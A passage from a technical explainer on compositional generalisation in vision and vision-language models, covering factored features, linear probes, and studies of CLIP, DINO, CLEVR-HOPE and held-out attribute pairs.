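red sphere = red cube − blue cube + blue sphere = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 3).

Subtracting the blue cube's features from the red cube's cancels the shape and leaves the step from blue to red, (3, 0). Adding that step to the blue sphere's features gives those of a red sphere. Trager and colleagues prove that features are factored exactly when such differences don't depend on the attributes that the two objects share.

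Different pairs of vectors for "red" and "cube" can have the same sum. Here *v*(red) could be (4, 0) and *v*(cube) could be (0, 1), but (3, 0) and (1, 1) also add up to (4, 1). More generally, adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves each object's vector unchanged. Researchers usually remove this ambiguity by subtracting the average object vector from every object's vector and requiring the vectors for each attribute type to add up to zero.

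Factored features are tightly constrained. If factored, the features of CLEVR's 96 kinds of object would span at most 1 + 1 + 7 + 1 + 2 = 12 dimensions, by a formula that Trager and colleagues derive, whereas 96 unrelated vectors of 2,048 numbers, the length of LXMERT's region vectors, would normally span 96.

### A reader that fails on the fourth object

A linear reader, also called a linear probe or linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose one reader learns shape and another learns colour from the three objects above, each placing its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The shape reader outputs "sphere" if the second number is above 2, and the colour reader outputs "red" if the first is above 2.5. Both classify a red sphere at (4, 3) correctly.

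Suppose the features are not factored, and the red sphere's vector is (4, 1.5). The readers are the same as before, because their training objects haven't changed. They get the colour right but classify the sphere as a cube, much as TbD-net recognised colours on any shape but recognised each shape only in the colours it had in training.

The features still contain the answer, since a reader that output "sphere" whenever the first number plus four times the second was above 9 would classify all four objects correctly. But the three training objects don't favour that rule over the simpler one. If they had included a red sphere, the reader could have learned which rule was correct.

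### More images and more combinations

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues studied when this arrangement appears in image classifiers trained from scratch. They gave two attributes *n* values each, making a grid of *n* × *n* combinations, and paired each value with *k* values of the other attribute in training. That left *n* × (*n* − *k*) combinations for testing. Most of the experiments used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with one linear reader for each attribute.

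When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two combinations during training, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations but often failed on new ones. In a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78%. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one attribute, by as little as 3%. Entanglement in these classifiers was often lopsided, as it was in TbD-net.

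Uselis and colleagues then gave the classifiers up to four times as many images of the same combinations, and accuracy on new ones was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This evidence is limited because each value appeared in only one combination. If every 3 in training is red and every red digit is a 3, no number of images can show whether a label refers to the digit or its color. But in a repeat on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of simple objects, more images didn't help even with two combinations per value.

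Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones, even when the number of images stayed the same. The table gives accuracy on new combinations for coloured digits (ten digits and ten colours) and for FunnySprites, a set of irregular shapes in 14 colours.

| Dataset | Network | Combinations per value | Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0 |
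| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1 |
| Coloured digits | Transformer | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 71.0 |
| Coloured digits | Transformer | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 94.5 |
| FunnySprites | ResNet-50 | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1 |
| FunnySprites | Transformer | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 66.0 |
| FunnySprites | Transformer | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | 57.3 |

Doubling the number of digit and colour combinations in training raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 points. It also made the two attributes much less dependent on each other. If all training combinations are equally common, the dependence is log₂(*n*/*k*), which falls from 1.32 bits to 0.32. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gain came from greater variety or lower dependence. On FunnySprites, both networks made many errors even when only one combination per value was missing from training, so training on a high share of combinations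 doesn't guarantee that a model will read the rest correctly.

### Three phases of feature learning

Uselis and colleagues next measured whether a linear reader could recover each attribute from the features when it trained on examples of every combination. They measured how well a sum of separate vectors reproduced the features using *R*², the share of their variation that the sum accounts for. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the vectors of different attributes. The cosine is zero when the vectors are perpendicular.

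| Share of combinations in training | What the features contain | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Attributes hard to recover, even for a reader trained on every combination | About the same as guessing |
| About 25% to 75% | Attributes fully recoverable, but features only partly factored | 60% to 80% |
| Above about 75% | Features largely factored, with *R*² above 0.8 and nearly perpendicular directions | Above 90% on most datasets |

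The boundaries are approximate, and the paper also gives 10% as the start of the middle phase. In that phase, a network is much like the model with its red sphere at (4, 1.5). The information is present, but a reader trained on familiar combinations reads from the wrong place.

The cut-offs probably don't apply to grids of every size. CLEVR-HOPE's training sets contain 75% to 96% of the combinations of the two attribute types, yet LXMERT's average gap ranged from under one point to more than 13. Uselis and colleagues also found that accuracy improved with the number of values, even when the number of combinations per value stayed the same.

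Across the phases, factored features and success on new combinations tend to appear together. This doesn't establish that the features cause the success, since more varied training could produce both.

### Why two combinations per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value can be enough to construct a linear reader that classifies all the other combinations correctly, if the features are already perfectly factored. Their theorem concerns a fixed feature extractor and two attributes with *n* values each, and it requires the vectors for all the values to jointly span 2*n* − 1 dimensions.

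Three colours and three shapes show why. Suppose the training objects are:

- red cube and red sphere
- blue sphere and blue cylinder
- green cylinder and green cube

Each object gives one equation, such as *v*(red) + *v*(sphere) = the average features of red spheres. The objects also form a chain, because each shares a value with the next. To find the vector of a red cylinder, start from the red sphere and exchange the sphere for a cylinder:

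red cylinder = red sphere − blue sphere + blue cylinder.

The same method gives the vectors for the blue cube and the green sphere. Once we know all nine vectors, we can build one reader that isolates the part of the features that varies with colour and another that isolates the part that varies with shape.

The proof uses a chain of this kind, which matters as much as the number of combinations. Suppose there were four colours and four shapes, with red and blue appearing only on cubes and spheres, and green and yellow only on cylinders and cones. Each value would again appear in two combinations, but no chain would connect red to cylinders, so the vector of a red cylinder would remain unknown.

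The condition about dimensions is meant to keep colour and shape separate in the features. If the step from blue to red were the same as the step from cube to sphere, a red cube and a blue sphere would have identical features, and no reader could distinguish them. The dimension count alone doesn't quite exclude this case. The final step of the proof directly assumes that differences in colour and differences in shape never overlap.

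The proof also treats the 2*n* equations as independent, but one follows from the rest. The error is harmless because the dependence reflects only the ambiguity between adding a vector to the colours and adding it to the shapes. Later work by the same researchers gives the correct count of 2*n* − 1.

The same reasoning applies to more attributes. With perfectly factored features, 12 well-chosen kinds of CLEVR object would determine the vectors of the other 84. CoGenT provides 64 kinds and CLEVR-HOPE between 72 and 92, depending on the held-out pair, and models still make mistakes, so either their features are not fully factored or their training doesn't produce the reader that the theorem describes.

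### Why different attributes need perpendicular directions

The second possibility can happen because the theorem concerns a reader that someone constructs from the recovered vectors, and ordinary training may produce a different one. In the next example, the features are factored but the step from cube to sphere is slanted, so it changes both numbers.

| Object | Features |
|---|---|
| Blue cube | (1, 1) |
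| Red cube | (4, 1) |
| Blue sphere | (−1, 3) |
| Red sphere, not in training | (2, 3) |

The first three objects still determine the fourth. But a shape reader that places its boundary as far as possible from the three training objects will output "sphere" only if the second number minus the first is above 2. For the red sphere the difference is 1, so it outputs "cube". The colour reader again outputs "red" only if the first number is above 2.5, which it isn't here, so the red sphere is classified as a blue cube.

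If the blue sphere had been missing instead of the red one, the shape reader would have learned to check only whether the second number is above 2, which gives the correct shape for all four objects. So with slanted features, what a reader learns depends on which combination is missing.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turned the question around. They asked what features must look like if trained readers do succeed on new combinations. Their definition of success has three requirements:

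- **Divisibility:** the readers leave room for every combination, so that some feature vector would receive each possible set of answers.
- **Transferability:** readers trained on any permitted selection of combinations classify the whole grid correctly.
- **Stability:** readers trained on different permitted selections assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, so divisibility adds no further requirement. If transferability and the third condition both hold, the features must be factored, and the steps for different attributes must be orthogonal (perpendicular).

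The proof assumes that the readers are linear, every attribute has two values, and training uses gradient descent with the logistic loss, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no decisions. It also assumes one of two rules for which selections of combinations are permitted. For *m* attributes, the first rule permits every selection of 2^(*m* − 1) + 1 combinations, just over half the grid. The second permits every selection made up of one starting combination and the *m* others that differ from it in a single attribute. With only colour and shape, both rules permit any three of the four objects.

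In that smallest case, leaving out the red sphere makes the blue sphere the only sphere in training. Gradient descent approaches the reader with the widest margin, which gives the blue sphere a shape score of +1 and the nearest point on the line between the two cubes a score of −1. Leaving out a different object makes another one the only example of its shape. Stability requires the reader to stay the same whichever object is left out, so every sphere must score exactly +1 and every cube exactly −1, whatever their colour. Colour scores behave in the same way.

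The reader also fixes a step from a lone sphere to the nearest point on the line between the cubes. Starting from the blue sphere, this step can't lower the "red" score, because the blue sphere already has the lowest possible score on that line. The reverse step, from the blue cube towards the spheres, can't lower it either. The score must therefore stay the same, so the step from the blue sphere must end exactly at the blue cube. The same step leads from the red sphere to the red cube, so the features are factored. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape and colour directions are perpendicular.

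Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse under the same training rule. If features are factored and perpendicular, any permitted selection is enough. For each attribute, the grid consists of 2^(*m* − 1) pairs of combinations that differ only in that attribute. A selection of 2^(*m* − 1) + 1 combinations must therefore include both members of some pair, and the reader can learn the right direction from that pair.

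### How much depends on stability

The requirement stated in the 2026 paper's title therefore holds only under the paper's assumptions, of which stability is the most demanding. A model can handle new combinations well after one particular round of training without satisfying the stability assumption. Uselis and colleagues give examples of features that are far from factored, with *R*² between 0.32 and 0.83, but still let linear readers classify every combination correctly. In some of these examples, many objects lie very close to a boundary, so a small change in the reader would cause errors.

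The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed and only the readers are retrained. A network usually learns its features from one dataset, so training on different combinations would change them too. Uselis and colleagues list this case as an open question, along with what happens when readers agree only approximately.

For attributes with more than two values, such as CLEVR's colours, they assume the result extends naturally but don't prove it. In a separate experiment without any network or images, they adjusted feature vectors and readers together for up to ten attributes with up to 96 values each. *R*² was at least 0.7 in most cases, and the directions of different attributes became closer to perpendicular as the number of attributes grew. This makes the extension plausible, but the experiment didn't test unseen combinations, because training used either all the combinations or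 a large random sample.

### How closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO fit

Researchers have measured this arrangement in three families of pretrained models. CLIP learns from image-caption pairs from the web to give an image and its caption similar vectors. SigLIP does the same with a different training loss, and DINO learns from images alone.

In 2025 tests, Uselis and colleagues recovered the vectors of attribute values from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute, but no model came close to the perfect score that fully factored features would allow. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation.

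They also trained ordinary readers on the pretrained features. The table shows the readers' accuracy on new combinations in FunnySprites, by the share of combinations included in their training.

| Features | Linear reader, 25% (%) | Linear reader, 93% (%) | Non-linear reader, 25% (%) | Non-linear reader, 93% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 59 | 79 | 55 | 82 |
| CLIP, large | 61 | 76 | 64 | 84 |
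| DINO, large | 68 | 86 | 70 | 95 |

Every reader needed varied combinations to do well, so pretraining wasn't a substitute for variety. The non-linear readers gained more from it, which suggests that some information about new combinations was present in a form that a linear reader couldn't use.

The 2026 paper covers more than two dozen models from these and related families. Uselis and colleagues first discarded the parts of the features that linear readers didn't use, then rescaled the rest so that no single direction could dominate the result.

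| Measure | Pretrained models | Network with random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *R*² | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset |
| Average cosine between directions of different attributes | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Average cosine between directions of the same attribute | 0.53 to 0.55 | not given |

A sum of separate vectors therefore accounts for about half of the variation, and even that may overstate how well the models fit. In one of the paper's invented examples, features with no information about the second attribute still had an *R*² of 0.56 after rescaling. The example has only two dimensions, so it isn't directly comparable, but it shows that features can get a middling score without being usefully factorised.

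The result for angles is clearer. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to about 84 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. Unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so some of this separation is expected. However, random vectors of 768 numbers, the length that the large CLIP model uses, would have an average cosine of about 0.03, so the attributes still overlap more than random directions would.

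Models with a higher *R*² also tended to have higher accuracy on new combinations. In the main test, the linear readers were trained on 10% of the combinations, but the relationship held when Uselis and colleagues varied that share from 0.1% to 99.9%. This relationship supports the theory, although better models may simply have both more orderly features and higher accuracy. Pretraining may also have included many of the "new" combinations, which were excluded only from the readers' training.

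### Several objects and changing questions

All these results concern which attributes an image contains. Visual question answering also requires binding, which means assigning each attribute to the right object. Adding up the attributes in a scene loses these assignments, but Smolensky's tensor products preserve them through multiplication. Uselis and colleagues explicitly leave binding out of their theory.

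CLIP shows how different the two abilities can be. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose the correct caption for a two-object CLEVR scene over one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a separate linear reader for each kind of object, for example to name the colour of the cube from CLIP's vector for the whole image. These readers were 96% accurate on new test scenes, against about 12% for guessing. As a control, they trained an encoder to register which attributes were present but not which object had them, and readers of its image vectors reached only 66%. CLIP's image features therefore contain much of the information about which attributes belong to which object, but CLIP makes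 little use of it when comparing images with captions. The researchers improved the matching by applying a single linear transformation to the caption vectors.

However, this isn't evidence about held-out pairs. A reader for cubes can learn to answer "red" only if its training includes red cubes, so the test scenes were presumably new only in which two coloured objects appeared together.

LXMERT avoids part of the binding problem because its detector usually gives each object its own vectors. It still has to read those vectors nonlinearly, and it does. A linear reader would only add the contributions of the object's features to those of the question's features. Given a rubber object and a metal one, it would have to answer "yes" when "Is it rubber?" is paired with the rubber object and "Is it metal?" with the metal one, and "no" when the questions are swapped. Each pair of cases contains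 both objects and both questions once, so the two "yes" scores have the same total as the two "no" scores. The "yes" scores therefore can't both be above the threshold while the "no" scores are both below it.

LXMERT's attention layers avoid this limit by multiplying question features with image features. The 2026 theory allows for non-linear layers by treating everything before the final linear step as part of the feature extractor. But LXMERT's layers change during training, and their output depends on the question as well as the image, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to LXMERT's results on CLEVR-HOPE.

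The detector's own vectors are easier to study because they stay fixed. Researchers could measure whether these vectors are more nearly factored for colour and shape than for size and material, where LXMERT's gaps were largest. If they are, that would suggest that the arrangement of the features contributes to the gaps.

Well-arranged features may not be enough for a non-linear reader. Kapl and colleagues gave a transformer every object's correct properties, and it still lost accuracy on new objects.

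## Testing on natural photographs and on models pretrained from the web

Nobody deliberately withheld combinations from the web photographs and captions used to pretrain these models, so researchers must show that a combination is absent from the training data before they can test a model on it as new. LXMERT's pretraining already raised this problem, and it is much harder to solve when the training data contains hundreds of millions of images.

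*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that pretrained language models may have already seen its "unseen" combinations. As a rough check, it compares results on a random split of the data with results on the new combinations. If a model does much worse on the new combinations, they are hard for it despite any earlier exposure, but equal performance could mean either that it recombined what it knew or that it had seen the combinations before.

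Researchers can improve these tests by dividing existing questions differently, checking which attribute combinations never occur in the pretraining data, or pretraining a smaller model on data they control.

### Dividing existing questions differently

Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) built *C-VQA* by rearranging the photographs and questions of the original VQA dataset. They reduced each question to its main words, so that "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" both became "what, color, cone". They then grouped questions with the same reduced form and the same answer, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in testing. For example, a model might train on questions about green plates and red stop lights, and get the question about a red plate only in the test. Words that appear in training make up 98.8% of all word occurrences in the test.

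The table compares models trained and tested on the original division with the same designs trained and tested on C-VQA.

| Model | Original division (%) | C-VQA (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with image features | 54.23 | 46.69 | −7.54 |
| Neural module network | 54.83 | 49.05 | −5.78 |
| Stacked attention | 55.86 | 45.25 | −10.61 |
| Question-image co-attention | 57.09 | 50.12 | −6.97 |
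| MCB, a 2016 competition winner | 60.97 | 54.15 | −6.82 |

The module network lost the least, almost six points. Agrawal and colleagues suspect it lost even that much because it also contains an LSTM that learns which answers are common. Each row compares two separately trained models on two different sets of questions, so these differences are not systematicity gaps.

C-VQA's training set leaves out particular pairings of question and answer rather than kinds of object. Judging from the published counts, about 82,000 of its 86,700 test images also appear in training with other questions. A model may therefore have trained on the same photograph of the red plate, paired with a question about the time of day.

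Some of the largest losses also have little to do with combining properties. In training, "living room" is a correct answer to "Which room is this?" but never to "What room is this?" The stacked attention model lost about 41 points on questions that begin "what room is", because models tended to give answers they had seen with that wording, such as "kitchen". Two other models lost most on questions such as "Is it daytime?", whose answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test. C-VQA therefore measures reliance on familiar answers at least as much as systematicity. VQA-CP is even further from a test of held-out pairs because it changes the answer frequencies, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) lists both as tests of composition.

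Later datasets allow more precise divisions. For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated 22 million questions from descriptions of the objects, attributes and relations in real photographs, and gave each question a program like those in CLEVR. *COVR* (2021) also attaches programs to its questions, which can involve up to five photographs. Researchers can use the programs to withhold chosen combinations of steps from training, much as CLOSURE does with synthetic scenes.

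In principle, the researchers could also use GQA's descriptions to remove an attribute pair from both questions and images. But the people who wrote the underlying descriptions didn't label everything, so some examples of the pair would remain. Any such split also controls only the last stage of training. A model pretrained on web captions has probably already been trained on examples of red plates, even if the researchers hold out the questions about them.

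### Searching the pretraining data for absent combinations

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) left CLIP models unchanged and looked for test examples that the pretraining data lacked. The models had been trained on public collections of about 3 million to 400 million images. The test examples came from Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, two standard sets of captioned photographs.

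The researchers used a list of 945 nouns from these captions. They counted an object as present in a pretraining example only if the caption mentioned it and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. A test example counted as new if each of its objects had occurred in pretraining, but never all of them together.

By this definition, 17% to 44% of the examples were new when the model had to find an image from its caption. When it had to find a caption from an image, the share was 89% to 98%, because photographs show many background objects that captions leave out. A model succeeded if the right match was among its first ten results. CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on known ones when searching from captions, and slightly worse on new ones when searching from images.

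Success on the new combinations also rose steadily with how often the individual objects had occurred in pretraining. For a test example with *n* objects, Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the frequencies *f* with a geometric mean:

average frequency = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If one object occurred a million times and another 100 times, this average is 10,000, whereas an ordinary average would be about 500,000, so the rare object counts heavily. This fits the assumption that a model has to recognise each object separately. If the probability of recognising one is 0.9 and the other 0.5, the probability of recognising both is 0.45. The relationship held for every model and collection tested, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them.

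This is encouraging, but the definition of "new" is broad. An image of a dog, a table and a kite counts as new if the three never occurred together, even if each pair often did. Wiedemer and colleagues leave counting pairs for later work. A pretraining photograph of a dog beside a kite also doesn't count as showing both if its caption mentions only the dog. Captions often leave objects out, so CLIP has probably seen some of the "new" combinations.

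The study also covers only objects, because attributes are harder to find automatically in millions of images. Wiedemer and colleagues expect similar results for combinations of an attribute and an object when the scene contains only that object, but they are less sure about scenes with several objects. A model can find a photograph of a dog and a kite without working out which of them is red.

A study of word pairs points partly the other way. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often words appeared together in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

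PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ].

PMI is zero if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they appear together less often. A pair containing a rare word doesn't automatically have a low PMI, so the measure separates unusual pairs from unusual words.

Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing a familiar kind of object together with something else, and asked CLIP to name the object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The image generator may have drawn odd pairs badly, since it also learned from existing images. But the difference was still 10 points when the researchers pasted small pictures of other things into real photographs. A much larger CLIP model narrowed the difference on the generated images only from 14.8 points to 13.4.

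The effect also appeared in visual question answering. LLaVA-1.5 connects CLIP's image encoder to a large language model, and Qu and Xie trained a version with a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M. On open-ended questions about photographs, this version scored 15 points lower when the words in the question and answer rarely occur together than when they often do. Unusual questions may be harder for other reasons too, so this is weaker evidence than the results on edited photographs.

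When the right answer was "yes", LLaVA was also more likely to give it if the words in the question often occur together. This bias could affect results on a test like CLEVR-HOPE's minimal one, where a biased model would tend to answer "no" to an unfamiliar phrase such as "rubber cylinder" whether or not it recognised the object.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise familiar objects in combinations it has rarely or never seen, but it does better on common combinations, whereas a fully systematic model would do equally well on both.

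### Pretraining CLIP on controlled mixtures

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) avoided the search by training CLIP models from scratch and withholding combinations of object and visual style. For example, a model might train on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, and then have to recognise sketches of dogs.

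The researchers started with base collections of about 0.5 million to 10 million mostly natural images, then added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple drawings called "quickdraw" images. The table gives accuracy on sketches of the withheld objects for models trained on the smallest base collection.

| Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
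| Photographs and sketches of other objects | 19.2 |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of other objects | 28.1 |
| The same, but only with sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3 |

The last row is the control that CLEVR-HOPE lacks. It shows that the sketches are difficult even when they aren't new, and that novelty lowers performance by about another 16 points (44.3 − 28.1).

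Variety helped here too, with other styles raising accuracy by about 9 to 11 points. But adding sketches of other objects to this mixture lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model may learn to assume that a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen sketched. To check, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. This supports their explanation, but it also makes the test easier, because a model that makes this assumption can no longer pick the wrong answers it favours.

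The clearest failure was on Quickdraw images. A model trained on a varied mixture recognised 50.7% of the drawings of objects it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of those of other objects. Captions that never mentioned the style didn't help. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed these drawings with fewer of the neurons it used for other styles, so what it had learned about objects from photographs apparently transferred poorly.

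These experiments offer much better control than a search through web data, but on a smaller scale. Even the largest base collection is one-fortieth the size of LAION-400M. The results may also not carry over to a colour or material that belongs to one object among several, because a style applies to the whole image.

### Caption-matching tests

Many studies of "compositionality" in vision-language models use tests such as Winoground and SugarCrepe, in which a model must match images with captions that differ only slightly. Winoground's captions contain the same words in a different order. SugarCrepe's wrong captions change a detail, such as an object or an attribute.

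These tests measure whether a model is sensitive to word order and assigns properties to the right objects, but not whether it can handle a new combination. A model could confuse "a red cube and a blue cylinder" with "a blue cube and a red cylinder" even after seeing all four kinds of object thousands of times. It could also pass because it had seen the tested combination before. Wiedemer and colleagues note that the combinations in such benchmarks are generally not checked against the pretraining data.

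In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) cite earlier criticism that Winoground also requires common sense and world knowledge. They add that SugarCrepe's correct captions are statistically more likely to resemble a model's training text, so a model might prefer them without using the image properly.

A single score also doesn't show where a model goes wrong. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, broke long captions into short ones about a single object, attribute or relation, such as "There is a dark brown sofa." They then made the same one-word error in the short caption and in the long one, and tested whether models preferred the correct version of each. Recognition is accuracy on the short captions, where guessing would score 50%. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy lost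 in the long captions:

integration gap = 1 − (accuracy on long captions / accuracy on short captions).

| Model | SugarCrepe (%) | Recognition (%) | Integration gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0 | 69.5 | 2.28 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 72.6 | 3.72 |
| MACCO | 84.7 | 70.8 | 0.43 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 86.1 | 1.75 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.9 | 89.4 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 89.8 | 0.18 |

CE-CLIP and MACCO are versions of CLIP with extra training in composition. CE-CLIP gained more on SugarCrepe, but its integration gap widened while MACCO's narrowed. The last three models are multimodal language models, which generate text in response to images and questions. Nearly all of Qwen3-VL's errors on long captions seem to come from details it also gets wrong in short ones. Human annotators scored about 94%, so Qwen3-VL doesn't have much room to improve.

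But even a short caption about a dark brown sofa combines an attribute with an object, so trouble with unusual pairs will lower a model's recognition score, not widen its integration gap. Gandhi and colleagues also found that models became less accurate on attributes as a caption mentioned more of them, and this remained a clear weakness in the multimodal language models.

In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) tested whether models need the image at all by replacing the images with plain gray ones. Six models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, still got 66% to 95% right on a set of questions that asked which of three statements described how two things were related. A model can reject a statement such as "the pants are wearing the man" without seeing the photograph. The image mattered much more for colour questions, where it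 added 18 to 39 points in the three models for which Chodavarapu reports the difference. The study didn't check whether the models had trained on the same photographs, so even these scores can't establish how well the models handle new combinations.

### Held-out attribute pairs in current models

Researchers have tested multimodal language models by withholding attribute pairs from fine-tuning. These tests show whether a model can extend what it learned in fine-tuning to other pairs, but its pretraining data may have included those pairs. Researchers do not appear to have pretrained such a model with an attribute pair removed from its data, or to have run CLEVR-HOPE on a current one.

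Pearson and colleagues ran this kind of test on three older pretrained models, using CLEVR-style images of single objects in eight colours and four shapes. The models chose among all 32 combinations, only some of which appeared in fine-tuning. The diffusion classifier in the table uses an image generator to find the label that best fits an image.

| Model | Seen pairs, before (%) | Unseen pairs, before (%) | Seen pairs, after (%) | Unseen pairs, after (%) |
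|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.6 | 87.4 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| ViLT | 50.0 | 44.9 | 94.7 | 77.2 |
| Diffusion classifier | 41.0 | 60.0 | 97.2 | 99.5 |

The scores before fine-tuning serve as a control for differences in difficulty between seen and unseen pairs. CLIP initially found the unseen pairs easier, so its gap of −4.4 points after fine-tuning understates how much less fine-tuning helped on them. It added 15 points on seen pairs and only about 4 on unseen ones. ViLT had the largest gap and made errors such as calling a gray cylinder a gray cube, while the diffusion classifier had no drop.

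Results on natural images were mixed. In *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SAM3, a recent model that outlines whatever a phrase describes. For overhead images of buildings, they kept only four combinations of roof type and use in the training data, such as flat roofs with industrial buildings. SAM3's average precision, a measure of how well it finds and outlines the right objects, was 15.0 on these combinations and 4.0 on unseen ones. On photographs of everyday objects, which had many more attributes, the drop was smaller, from 42.2 to 37.9.

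Each roof type in the building images appeared with only one use, so the roof type revealed the use. The larger loss on these images fits the pattern in synthetic scenes, though the two sets of images differ in many other ways. When Wang and colleagues changed the model to process each attribute separately and require all of them to match, precision on the unseen building combinations rose to 7.1.

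In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of current multimodal language models. They fine-tuned four models to count one to nine objects in simple synthetic images. The training objects were plus signs in six colours, and white circles, squares, triangles and stars. The test used the 24 combinations of those six colours and four shapes, such as blue stars and magenta squares. Some models learned to give the number directly, and others to point at each object first.

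| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After, counting directly (%) | After, pointing first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 66.8 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.7 | 93.0 | 99.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 87.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 86.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

These near-perfect scores may not reflect systematicity, because the images contain only the objects to be counted. A model could ignore the words "blue stars", count everything in the image and always be right. The test sets also contain only unseen pairs, so there is no score on seen pairs from which to calculate a gap.

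In a further, more informative experiment, Alghisi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on images with up to three distractor objects, then asked them to count blue stars among as many as nine. With nine distractors, InternVL3.5 pointed at exactly the right objects in 99.1% of images and the larger Qwen2.5-VL in 95.8%. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL did so in only about 70%.

The number of test images suggests that the distractors in each image were all of one kind, with the 23 other combinations used equally often. Three of those combinations are blue and five are stars. A model that relied only on colour would therefore be right in 20 of 23 cases (87%), and one that relied only on shape in 18 of 23 (78%). The two best models scored higher than both, so they must have used colour and shape together.

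That is good evidence for one pair, blue stars, which Alghisi and colleagues chose because the models had counted them most accurately. Blue stars are not rare on the web. The fine-tuning data alone would have been a poor guide, since every coloured object in the main training set was a plus sign. Colour gave 0.97 bits of information about shape in that set, about four times the highest value in CLEVR-HOPE. The models' success probably depended heavily on what they had learned about coloured shapes in pretraining.

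All four are open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Alghisi and colleagues left out closed commercial models because outsiders can't fine-tune them and the models may use external tools to count.
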